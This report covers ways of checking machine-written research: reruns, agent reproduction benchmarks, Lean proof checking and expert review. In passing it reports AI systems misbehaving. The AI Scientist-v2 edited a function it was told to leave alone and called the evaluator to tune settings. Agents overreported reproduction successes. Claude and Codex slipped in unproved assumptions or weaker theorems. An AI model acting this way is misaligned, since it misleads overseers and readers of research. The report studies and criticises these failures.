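Every method section leaves something out, so a judge has to decide which omissions matter. Meng and colleagues told their judge to flag only a fundamentally different algorithm. But when they sorted the findings from 25 misaligned papers, excluding those from The AI Scientist-v2, only 15 papers had a finding of a fundamentally different algorithm. In the other ten, the judge mostly flagged a component that was missing, incomplete or much simpler than described. Some of those findings may be right, depending on how much the component matters.

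The STAR paper presents the quick approximation as part of its contribution, so the approximation's absence clearly misleads readers. An AI-Researcher paper is harder to judge. It describes starting a search from several points, but the code makes a single pass from one. The difference is minor if every starting point leads to much the same answer, but if the problem has many poor local solutions, the extra starting points may be the main reason to expect the method to work. Someone who works on such problems can often tell which kind it is, while a model judge comparing text with code has no good way to determine this.

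The running example has similar cases. If the code raises the step size gradually for the first few hundred steps before the cosine schedule begins, most specialists would consider this routine and forgive the paper for not mentioning it. If the schedule lowers the step size by only 5% over the whole run, a specialist would say that the experiment hardly tested a cosine schedule, even though the code contains one.

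Rule violations can need the same kind of judgment. For some papers, The AI Scientist-v2 changed a function that the task explicitly said to leave alone, which any programmer can confirm. For others, it called the evaluator inside the solution to tune the solution's settings. It could have tuned them legitimately by trying one setting per round and reading the official score, so breaking the rule may have done little except save time. Someone who knows the benchmark would have to judge whether the resulting score is still a fair measure of the method.

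## What independent reruns of experiments show

The checks described so far rely on files the research system left behind. Repeating the experiment produces new evidence, so it can expose a result that the logs support but nobody else can obtain. Researchers use "reproduce" and "replicate" for everything from recounting saved predictions to collecting new data. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these they did.

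### Four grades of repetition

A checker could repeat the work behind the 84.2% in the running example in four ways.

| Grade | In the example | Errors it can expose | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the metric from saved outputs | Count the correct answers in the file of predictions | Copying and averaging mistakes, a faulty metric | Forged predictions, any fault in the training |
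| Rerunning the code | Train the model again with the supplied script | Numbers the code does not produce, missing files | Leaks, an unfair baseline, a method section that describes different code |
| Reimplementing from the text | Write new training code from the paper alone | Leaks and bugs in the original code, steps the paper omits | Faults in the design, such as a badly tuned baseline |
| Testing the claim on new data | Try the schedule on another dataset | Tuning to the test set, effects limited to one dataset | An unfair comparison, if the checker repeats it |

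Rerunning the original code would repeat a leak such as the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist-v2's workshop paper, but someone who wrote new code from the paper would probably keep the test data separate and get a lower score. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet describe other faults that survive a rerun in *Position* (2026), such as leaving difficult items out of the test or stopping training when the test score peaks. A rerun with the same random seed also repeats a lucky result, so the checker should change the seed.

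For the least demanding kind of rerun, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit their result files and evaluation code with each paper, for a reviewer to run. Five experienced reviewers needed about 5 minutes with a short script and between 45 minutes and an hour with a longer one. Authors could still forge the result files, unless the computing platform saves them.

### Deciding whether two results match

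Honest runs of the same experiment often differ slightly, so a checker needs a tolerance. In their audit of 75 papers, Meng and colleagues ran each evaluator five times and allowed a relative difference of

max(1%, 3σ/|s̄|),

where s̄ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 4,300 and the standard deviation 40. Three standard deviations are 120, or 2.8% of the mean. That is more than 1%, so the tolerance is 2.8%. A reported score of 4,450 is 150 above the mean, or 3.5%, and fails. If the standard deviation were only 10, the 1% minimum would apply and the paper could be off by 43.

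Five runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a measured value of 40 is compatible with a true value from about 24 to 115. The rule also tests a single score, but most papers claim a difference between two. In the running example, the scores from the three seeds (82.6%, 83.1% and 84.2%) have a standard deviation of 0.8, which gives a tolerance of about 2.5 points around their mean of 83.3%. The reported 84.2% would pass, even though the tolerance is larger than the paper's claimed lead of 2.1 points. To test a claimed improvement, a checker should rerun both methods and compare the differences.

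A mismatch in a rerun does not prove that the reported number was false. In two papers from The AI Scientist-v2, the code tuned its settings only if an environment variable was unset. The auditors' system had that variable set, so the code used its default settings, and one program scored 22.34 instead of 26.26.

### From claims to runnable plans

In *PaperDoctor* (September 2026), Lin, Hu and colleagues tried to rerun experiments from 40 papers with public code and data. They took ten papers from each of four venues: Agents4Science, a conference for machine-written papers; ICML, a leading machine-learning conference; and the journals Nature Communications and Nature Human Behaviour. The ICML papers were among those the conference had selected for special presentation. For each paper, an AI system worked through these steps.

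1. It extracted every claim that rested on an experiment, an average of 43.8 per paper.
2. It turned the claims that needed a run into plans, each with a command, a target number and a priority. There were 14.5 plans per paper.
3. It checked whether each plan was ready to run. Only 18% were.
4. It tried to resolve the problems that blocked the rest, and in the end ran 7.7 plans per paper.
5. It compared each result with the paper and recorded a pass, a warning for a partial match, or an error for a crash or a wrong number. A model made this decision in context, without a fixed tolerance.

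About 39% of the plans that ran passed, or roughly three per paper. The pass rate was 49% for plans that repeated a statistical analysis, 39% for those that ran an already trained model, and 11% for those that trained a model from scratch. Training requires the original software, data and computing power all at once, so more can go wrong.

Some errors were found without a new experiment. A Nature Communications paper on microscopy reported that a change to the training had nearly doubled recall, but in the data published with the paper, recall rose by at most a factor of 1.14.

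### Why machine-written papers failed earlier but matched more often

The machine-written papers and the ICML papers failed at different points.

| | Agents4Science | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 86 | 167 |
| Stopped before any command ran | 68 | 35 |
| Ran | 18 | 132 |
| Matched the paper | 13 | 19 |
| Matched, as a share of plans that ran | 72% | 14% |
| Matched, as a share of all plans | 15% | 11% |

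The fifth row is weak evidence that machine-written papers are more reliable, because the last row shows almost no difference and the 18 plans that ran may have been the easiest of the 86. Machine-written papers may also contain more small analyses, which pass more often than training runs, while ICML papers often depend on long training. Lin and colleagues do not break down the kinds of rerun by venue, so this explanation is untested.

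The 68 failures are also hard to interpret. Restricted data stopped some plans, and others were near-duplicates of a blocked plan, so one missing dataset could account for several failures. Each group contains only ten papers, and plans from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, so the 13 matches could come from a few papers. Lin and colleagues warn against using pass rates to rank venues by quality.

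Even a real difference in match rates would not show which papers are sounder, because a rerun can reproduce a paper's numbers exactly even when the paper describes its code incorrectly. When the same system compared the text with the code, it found an average of 8.4 problems per machine-written paper, against 2.4 to 4.6 in the other three groups. One paper, on catalysts, described encoding materials with a language model called SciBERT, but its code used a different, smaller model throughout.

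### How well AI agents repeat experiments

If agents could repeat experiments reliably, reruns would be cheap enough to use widely. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The researchers chose one central result per paper and fixed the tolerance and computing budget in advance. They sorted the papers into three groups according to what the papers' authors had released, such as weights (the learned parameters of a trained model).

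| Released by the authors | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Lack of computing time explains few of the failures, since unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, it followed the method faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions for comparison, so they could not tell whether the cause was the agent, random variation or the paper.

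The agents overreported their successes in some cases and underreported them in others. Together they reported 128 successes, while a model judge that examined the logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43, of which the judge confirmed only 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent, reported 19 and the judge confirmed 27. The judge's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (F1 of 0.82).

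The test excluded models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, so its results are weak evidence of how the best agents would perform. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on the date it was tested.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 93 tasks that require specialized simulation software and cover 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry and robotics. After each attempt, the evaluators deleted the agent's outputs, ran its code again in a clean environment and graded only the new results. GPT-6 Astra did best, earning an average of 59.08% of the available credit, but it scored above 90%, the threshold for full reproduction, on only 13.98% of the tasks.

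The agents were better at building and running simulations than at showing that the results supported the paper's claim. Across all ten agents, average scores were about 62% for both modeling and execution but 43% for validation. A simulation can run without errors and still represent the wrong physical system. On one task, GPT-6 Astra received full credit for running a simulation of an optical component but 42% for validation.

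The causes of these failures are easier to identify than those in RECLAIM. An expert had already completed a working version of every task in the same environment, and two other experts had reviewed it, so when an agent failed, the cause was probably the agent and not the paper.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) approached the same question by training an agent. In each of their 310 tasks, the agent must reproduce one figure from a well-known paper within an hour, using one-seventh of a GPU (the type of chip used to train most AI models). If the full experiment would take too long, the agent must design a faithful smaller version. An AI model then scores the figure, the experiment behind it and the agent's honesty. The trained agent, Faraday, delegates its coding to GPT-5.5.

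On papers from fields it had not trained on, Faraday scored 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone. Both used the same papers and coding model, so at least part of GPT-5.5's lower score was due to GPT-5.5 itself. Researchers have relied on many of these papers for years, so a poor replication is more likely to come from an agent's mistake than from a false result. An effect that appears only in large models may also vanish in a replication limited to one hour, which would not cast doubt on the original.

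### When the paper is incomplete or inconsistent

Even a perfect agent can fail to reproduce a result if the paper's description fits several different analyses. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from Nature. Eleven of the papers did not fully specify how to get from the public data to the published number.

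The team looked more closely at one further paper, from The Astrophysical Journal. It reports that a population of old stars near the center of the Milky Way has a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). The agents found three plausible ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the region near the galaxy's plane, and two ways to handle a known bias in the distance measurements. The resulting 12 analyses gave values from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to 2.7.

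With 12 values spread over that range, one might land near 2.7 by chance, so the match is only weak evidence that the authors used that analysis. The matching analysis did include a correction for the distance bias that the paper mentions. The agents had read about this correction but only realized that it affected the final number when they compared all 12 results. Every attempt reproduced the paper's qualitative finding that these stars concentrate toward the center, but most would have failed a strict numerical test.

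In other cases the paper contradicts its own code. In *Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 60 papers on computational quantum science and had experts review the discrepancies. They found gaps or inconsistencies in 18 of the papers.

- One paper stated that its model considered a single feature at each decision, but the code used all of them. Following the text removed the method's reported advantage, and following the code restored it.
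- Another reported a clustering score of 0.59, while the agents got 0.29. The published value required a two-step procedure that the paper never mentioned.
- A third reported a variance of 0.49 for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. The variance of such a quantity cannot exceed 0.25. The code had calculated the variance of something else, and rerunning it did not give the published values either.

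The team corrected the papers it could and excluded the one it could not. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5.5 reproduced about 93% of the remaining 59, while the weakest combination of model and software reproduced 19%. The 93% is partly due to the corrections. For the clustering paper, for example, the experts changed the target from the exact score to the overall conclusion. Still, both agents were tested on the same papers, so whether a rerun fails can depend heavily on the agent.

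### What a failed replication by an agent means

In a hypothetical set of 100 papers, 20 report a result that their method cannot produce. An agent that reproduces 41% of the 80 sound results and, through luck or error, 5% of the 20 unsound ones would fail on about 47 sound papers and 19 unsound ones. Only 29% of its failures would be on unsound papers, not much more than the 20% expected from picking papers at random. If the agent instead reproduced 93% of the sound results, it would fail on about 6 sound papers and 19 unsound ones, and 77% of its failures would be on unsound papers.

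Successes are more informative, even from a weak agent. In the first case, the agent would succeed on 33 sound papers and one unsound one. This assumes that someone has checked that the number came from a real run, since nine of the runs in RECLAIM repeated a value from the released files. A success also doesn't rule out a leak in the original code.

Repeated attempts to reproduce a paper can help separate the agent's mistakes from the paper's. In the summer of 2026, 1,221 participants in a 19-day challenge organized by the company Hugging Face used coding agents to test papers from ICML 2026. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266. For 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested, and for 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. Some of those teams must have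 made a mistake or tested something different, so a single failed attempt would have been a poor reason to reject any of these 242 papers.

A failed rerun shows that one agent, with a given budget, could not get the result from the material available. This is a useful measure of documentation. For the failure to count as evidence against the result itself, the agent should also have succeeded on similar papers known to be sound and run the experiment at the original scale. The best evidence is a specific cause that a person can confirm, such as the impossible variance in the quantum paper.

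### Human success rates and costs

People also fail to reproduce many papers. In *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 63.5%, counting a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held. Hicsonmez and colleagues note that the rate rose to 85% when the original authors helped. Many of the failures without that help may therefore have come from missing details, although authors who answer questions may also do more careful work.

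Raff's rate is far above the 15% that the best agent in RECLAIM achieved without code. But the agents had one attempt at each paper and had to reproduce a specific number, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Having the code doesn't guarantee success for people either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a study that tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded for two.

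The best-known rates from psychology and economics belong to the fourth grade, because the researchers recruited new participants. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Statistically significant effects were reported in 97% of the original studies but found in only 36% of the repetitions. Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11 of them (61%). Rerunning the original analysis code might have succeeded for nearly all of these studies, including those whose effects did not reappear.

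Computing is often the smaller part of the cost of a rerun. Runs in RECLAIM cost $12.21 on average, including about five hours on a high-end GPU, which works out to $66 per confirmed reproduction. The average is low partly because some agents gave up early. Agents did much worse on papers that needed up to 96 GPU-hours, reproducing only one result in 48 attempts. In PaperBenchX, agents worked on each task for an average of five and a half hours, after experts with doctoral-level training had spent about ten hours preparing and validating it. Someone who reruns a single paper can skip much of that preparation, but then a failure is harder to interpret. These costs make it important to choose carefully which papers to rerun.

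### What laboratory science adds

When an experiment involves cells, chemicals or instruments, a checker can rerun only the analysis. In PaperDoctor's test, laboratory procedures accounted for 46% of the blocked plans from Nature Communications. If the measurements are wrong or invented, rerunning the analysis still gives the published result.

Repeating a laboratory experiment requires new samples, often from a different supplier, and a person or robot with the right skills. Each of these can change the outcome, so a repetition always tests the claim under somewhat new conditions. In a survey of about 1,600 researchers cited by Hicsonmez and colleagues, more than 70% had failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. These figures are not failure rates, because they include researchers who failed only once in a long career.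 Scientists who repeat their own experiments already have the protocol and know the details that a paper leaves out, so better documentation alone would not prevent all such failures.

A research system that directs laboratory work could at least record the batch of each material, the instrument settings and the raw readings. An auditor could then check that the measurements took place and that the analysis used them correctly. Another laboratory would still have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the effect is real, which may take weeks and require a specialist.

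## What a proof checker settles and what reviewers must read

Theorems need no rerun, because anyone who doubts one can check the proof. Experts may need weeks to check a long proof, but a computer can do it far faster if someone has written the proof in a language that a proof checker accepts.

### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular program among mathematicians for checking such proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, its large library of already checked theorems.

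1. A person or an AI system writes the theorem's statement in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or new ones.
2. They write the proof, usually as a series of commands that ask Lean to fill in routine arguments.
3. Lean expands the commands into a fully explicit proof, in which each step uses a definition, a rule of logic or an earlier theorem.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the explicit proof and rejects it if any step does not follow.

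Only the proof checker's kernel has to be trustworthy, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how. The check is deterministic and almost never accepts a bad proof. A failure to formalize a proof is much weaker evidence that the proof is wrong. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) had Claude formalize 11 results about a standard method for solving equations. Claude proved eight and left three open because Mathlib lacked some of the background theory. Aristotle, a specialized AI prover, then proved all three.

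The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and that several turned up in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner has not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug without being asked. The usual precaution is to run the explicit proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since these are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker formally proved to be incapable of accepting a false proof.

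### Four things left to check

A file can compile without errors and still not prove the paper's theorem.

| What to check | What can go wrong | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and Lean gives only a warning | A program |
| Axioms | The code assumes a fact instead of proving it | A program can list the axioms, but a person has to judge any beyond Lean's three standard ones |
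| Definitions | A term means something different in the code and in the paper | Someone who reads both |
| Statement fidelity | The formal theorem has an extra assumption, leaves out a case or reaches a weaker conclusion | Someone who reads both |

Adding an axiom to a formal proof can be reasonable. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) formalized the main theorems of seven research papers and entered most results cited from earlier work as axioms, because referees don't normally recheck those results either. A reviewer then has to confirm that each axiom matches the cited theorem, which is a stricter version of checking that a citation supports a claim.

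A single detail can make a definition wrong. Fermat's last theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that an AI system that overlooked this could produce a certified proof that the theorem is false.

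### Three theorems that compile

Suppose a paper proves that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Lean accepts all three of these theorems, without placeholders or added axioms:

```lean
theorem faithful (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := ha.add_odd hb

theorem assumed (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b)
    (h : Even (a + b)) : Even (a + b) := h

theorem empty_case (a b : ℕ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b)
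    (h : a < 0) : Even (a + b) := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

The brackets contain the assumptions, the conclusion comes just before ":=", and the proof comes just after. The first theorem matches the paper. The second assumes the conclusion, names it h, and returns h as the proof. The third assumes that a is less than 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem covers no cases, and the same proof would work if the conclusion were that a + b is odd.

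These faults are easy to see in two lines, but an extra assumption in a research paper can look like an ordinary technical condition. AI agents add such assumptions when a proof is hard. Tekriwal's team found that Claude, unless explicitly told not to, assumed inequalities it should have proved. Another agent, Codex, could not prove a theorem about functions of several variables, so it proved the one-variable version instead. It restored the full statement, with the placeholder `sorry` for the missing proof, only after the team reminded it of an instruction in its prompt: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem."

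### Paper2Lean: how often the statements match

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such faults are. Their AI system translated 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean, including every definition, lemma and theorem it extracted. People wrote these papers between 1983 and 2024, so the study tests machine translation rather than machine-written research. All 20 translations compiled without placeholders.

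Four experts in optimization who also knew Lean then compared the formal statements with the papers, two experts per paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful (95.7%) and 21 unfaithful. However, the counts for the individual papers add up to 24 unfaithful items out of 497, which lowers the rate slightly to 95.2%. The total of 494 seems to be the number of Lean files.

The rate per paper is less reassuring for anyone relying on a whole formalized paper. Seven of the 20 papers, or roughly one in three, had at least one unfaithful statement. Three of those seven contained 17 of the 24 unfaithful statements.

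One of the faulty statements is a longer version of the second theorem above. A paper remarks that the path of a system converges in a strong sense if the system has a particular property. The Lean version assumes the property and then concludes it, without mentioning the path, so its entire proof is "id", the function that returns its input. The AI system's own check of meaning had passed this statement.

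In another case, a paper proves that the speed of a moving point shrinks faster than 1/t. The Lean version assumes several facts that the paper derives, including that the velocity tends to zero. The formal theorem is true, but it leaves out much of the paper's proof.

An added assumption can also be right. One paper's proof invokes "by hypothesis" a condition that its theorem doesn't list. The reviewers accepted a Lean version that added the condition, since the paper's argument depends on it. A reviewer has to read the paper's proof as well as the theorem statement to tell this case from the previous one.

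### Aids for checking fidelity

The simplest aid is to freeze the statement before anyone tries to prove it. Soltani Moakhar's team uses a program that pastes the original statement over the prover's version and compiles the file again, so the prover cannot substitute an easier one. Paper2Lean also froze statements, but it allowed new assumptions after repeated failures, and the assumptions about the moving point seem to have entered this way. Freezing also preserves any mistake already in the statement.

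In back-translation, a model that has not seen the paper translates the Lean code into ordinary language, and a second step compares the result with the original theorem. Soltani Moakhar's team uses two different models for this and also has them compare the code with the theorem directly. A program first removes comments from the code because they could reveal its intended meaning to the models. One confirmed discrepancy is enough to reject the statement. Both models can still misread the paper in the same way, particularly when a theorem relies on context from several pages earlier.

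The same team tests new definitions by trying to prove well-known facts about them. For example, if a definition of graph coloring mistakenly let neighboring points share a color, nobody could prove that a triangle needs three colors. But an attempt may fail only because the prover is weak, and a wrong definition can still satisfy the facts chosen for the test.

Comparison tools check whether two formal statements are the same. They are very reliable, but they need a trusted statement to compare against, and a new theorem in a research paper rarely has one.

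A dashboard can reduce how much a person has to read. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a library of 20 fully formalized papers on economics and computation, with almost a million lines of Lean. Each paper has a short file containing only its definitions and theorem statements, which a reviewer can compare with the paper and mark as checked. Garg notes that the review still depends on people who can read Lean. Much of the supporting library has also not been validated, so a statement that looks correct could rely on a faulty definition there.

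*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that presents questions to a paper's author in ordinary mathematical notation. When its developers tried it on their own papers, five of seven results in one paper and 15 of 29 in another needed revision. One formula gave 3/2 in a case where the true effect was 3/4. A wholly machine-written paper has no author who can settle what an unclear sentence was supposed to mean, so a reviewer has to choose an interpretation and record it.

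### A human audit of ten machine-made proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal model had produced the arguments, people had prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model had then formalized the results in Lean. The public files listed no placeholders for the main results of the ten chapters, but they did not cover every claim in the manuscripts.

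Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of individual chapters, one to three per chapter. Some reviewers recalculated constants or checked lemmas, while others looked at the structure of the argument or compared it with the Lean statements. They reported no confirmed substantive error that still stands in a principal result.

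The one apparent error turned out to be the reviewer's mistake. A formula in Chapter 6, on quantum information, gives the probability that an event fails, which the manuscript marks with a bar over the event's symbol. Automatic text extraction from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to give the probability that the event succeeds. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but did not apply to the manuscript's, so the auditors withdrew it. PDF extraction also caused İlter's false citation errors.

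The main remaining reservation is about Chapter 8, on a conjecture about volumes. One reviewer recommended minor revision, and another recommended major revision because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. Neither found an error. If the Lean statement matches the chapter's theorem, the theorem is true and only the printed argument is in doubt. Nobody had fully reconstructed that argument, and the same is true of parts of other chapters. In Chapter 1, for instance, a reviewer independently obtained the central constant, about 0.6044, but did not rederive all the estimates behind it.

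Later papers provide further evidence, though they differ in what they confirm.

- For Chapter 7, a later paper proved a stronger theorem on the difficulty of a computational problem. If its definitions match, OpenAI's result follows from it.
- For Chapter 4, another paper also refuted the conjecture in question, but with one pair of examples, while OpenAI's theorem gives an infinite family.
- For Chapter 3, mathematicians reused the method to build new examples, which required them to engage with how it works.

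Sienicki and Sienicki organized the audit's reviews and took part in them, and they warn that 18 documents do not mean 18 independent reviewers. The absence of confirmed errors is encouraging, but it would be much weaker evidence without the Lean proofs.

### Certifying the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct, using four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

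1. Is the statement right? Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge could not have adapted it to suit his proof.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules and no errors.
3. Does it prove that statement? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical.
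4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers accepted it, including two with formal proofs of their own soundness. Sutherland found that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and one checker needed less than 28 minutes for the whole proof.

This example shows how little people have to read in the best case. The statement was short, famous and already in the library, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines to know that the theorem was true. Most research papers introduce their own definitions and theorems, which makes the first question much harder to answer.

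In September 2026, OpenAI released about 230,000 lines of code, written for the proof checker Lean, for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The proof covers a version of the problem with an added force. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports two disputes that a longer Lean proof would not have resolved, one over credit and the other over whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

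### Credit for earlier work

A proof checker doesn't test whether a paper credits earlier work, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who first thought of its steps. The reviewers of Chapter 5 in OpenAI's August collection considered the proof very likely correct, but its general tools were already established, and they asked for a clearer account of which parts were new. A resolver can confirm that every listed reference exists, but it can't detect that an important one is missing. Finding missing references and judging whether the theorem matters both require someone who knows the field.

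### Papers with only informal proofs

Most mathematical papers still have no formal proof, and some formal proofs cover less than they appear to. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 machine-written mathematics papers, of which around 45% came with some Lean code, according to the Xena post. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

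AI proof reviewers can look for such errors without a formal proof. Soltani Moakhar's system includes a critic that reads an informal proof from top to bottom and lists questions about hidden assumptions, undefined terms, missing cases and appeals to a "standard argument". *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a reviewer that found nontrivial mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints claiming to solve central problems.

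A result of 11 out of 11 shows that the tool can find mistakes, but not that it can recognize a sound paper, because it passed none of the 11. A mistake in a proof also doesn't make the theorem false, since the proof may be repairable. The count doesn't show how many mistakes the tool missed, and Garg warns that a model's failure to find an error is not enough evidence that a proof is correct. To limit false alarms, PaperFormalizer calls a result wrong only if its reviewer finds a counterexample, which an expert can check much faster than a general objection.

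Expert reviewers of a long proof usually divide the work, so their reports need to state what each of them checked. Sienicki and Sienicki use four outcomes:

- a confirmed error, with a counterexample or an invalid step
- an unresolved gap, where the paper does not justify a necessary step
- an omission in the explanation, which a reader can fill without changing the claim
- incomplete verification, where the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge

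The last outcome is the most useful addition to an ordinary referee report. "No error found" may mean that a specialist rederived every estimate or that nobody looked at them. In Chapter 2, for example, the reviewers found no error but said the parts on representation theory needed another specialist. An organizer can use such notes to decide which pages to send to whom.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

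Klowden and Tao argue that mathematicians want a proof to be correct and also to explain why the theorem is true, which steps overcome the main difficulty and whether the method might apply elsewhere. People tend to include these explanations as they write. An AI system trained only to produce formally correct proofs might leave them out, producing what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but offer little insight. The Riemann proof fits this description so far. Two days after the proof's release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody yet understood it.

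One reply is that people can use a certified theorem without understanding its proof. Many results in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a certified proof of it would mean they no longer depend on a conjecture. In Lean, a later paper can import a theorem and build on it. Mathematicians have also accepted proofs that no person could fully check by hand, such as the computer-assisted proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture, though Klowden and Tao note that both were controversial at first.

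The reply is convincing for the theorem but not for the method. A number theorist can cite the Riemann hypothesis today, but adapting its proof to a related problem requires knowing why the proof works. Mathematicians adapted the construction in Chapter 3 of OpenAI's collection within weeks, working from a readable manuscript, whereas Alpöge's 17 million lines came with only a short explanatory note.

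## Expert judgment of soundness, novelty and importance

A paper can have real references, traceable numbers and a valid proof and still not be worth publishing, so experts also judge its soundness, novelty and importance. A paper is sound if its methods and evidence support its conclusions, novel if it adds something that earlier work does not contain, and important to the extent that it changes what other people do or believe.

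### Hard cases

Suppose a machine-written paper shows, with many seeds and several datasets, that a cosine learning-rate schedule beats a constant learning rate. The paper is sound but not new, because researchers have used cosine schedules for about ten years. If the paper instead tests a schedule based on the digits of pi, the result is almost certainly new and may be sound, but it is unimportant.

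Negative results are harder to judge. One paper from FARS, the system that generated 166 papers, tested an explanation for the success of Attention Sorting, a technique that reorders the documents a language model reads. The explanation was insufficient. Reviewers praised the test as clear and falsifiable and rated the paper 6, 6 and 4 out of 10, among the best ratings in the collection.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe a much weaker negative result. They asked an agent to design a detector for shifts in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal would. The expert who graded the paper called this "a huge leap". The experiments supported only the claim that the signals the agent tried had failed.

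Importance also depends on soundness, because a false result has little value even if it addresses a major problem. A reviewer may therefore give a flawed paper on such a problem a high importance score, because the result would matter if true, or a low one, because of the flaws. Review forms should specify whether to score importance as if the results were correct.

### The FARS reviews

The company Analemma ran FARS for 417 hours at a cost of about $1,120 per paper. It kept all the completed papers, including weak ones and negative results, which makes the collection more informative than a few selected successes. Analemma then selected 88 volunteer reviewers from 583 applicants. Most of the 88 were doctoral students, all had reviewed before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20 papers. Fifty-five of them wrote a total of 282 usable reviews of 140 papers.

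The review form followed ICLR's, with an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and an acceptance threshold of 6. Reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Their instructions were not to penalize short papers and to treat a rigorous negative result as a full contribution.

Reviewers had each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and had to check the paper for eight kinds of integrity failure. A language model counted the mentions in the table below from the text of the reviews. The last column shows how many of the reviews with a mention also recorded a formal integrity violation.

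| Failure | Example | Reviews that mention it | With a formal violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design | The new method gets more computing time than the baseline | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | The abstract and a table give different numbers | 37 | 19 |
| Poor reasoning or language | Stacked hedges, or confident statements that are wrong | 31 | 4 |
| Hallucinated method or baseline | The paper describes one model and the code runs another | 22 | 20 |
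| Fabricated or untraceable result | A table contradicts the logs | 21 | 16 |
| Hallucinated citation | The reference does not exist or does not support the claim | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical error | A proof misapplies a theorem | 7 | 3 |
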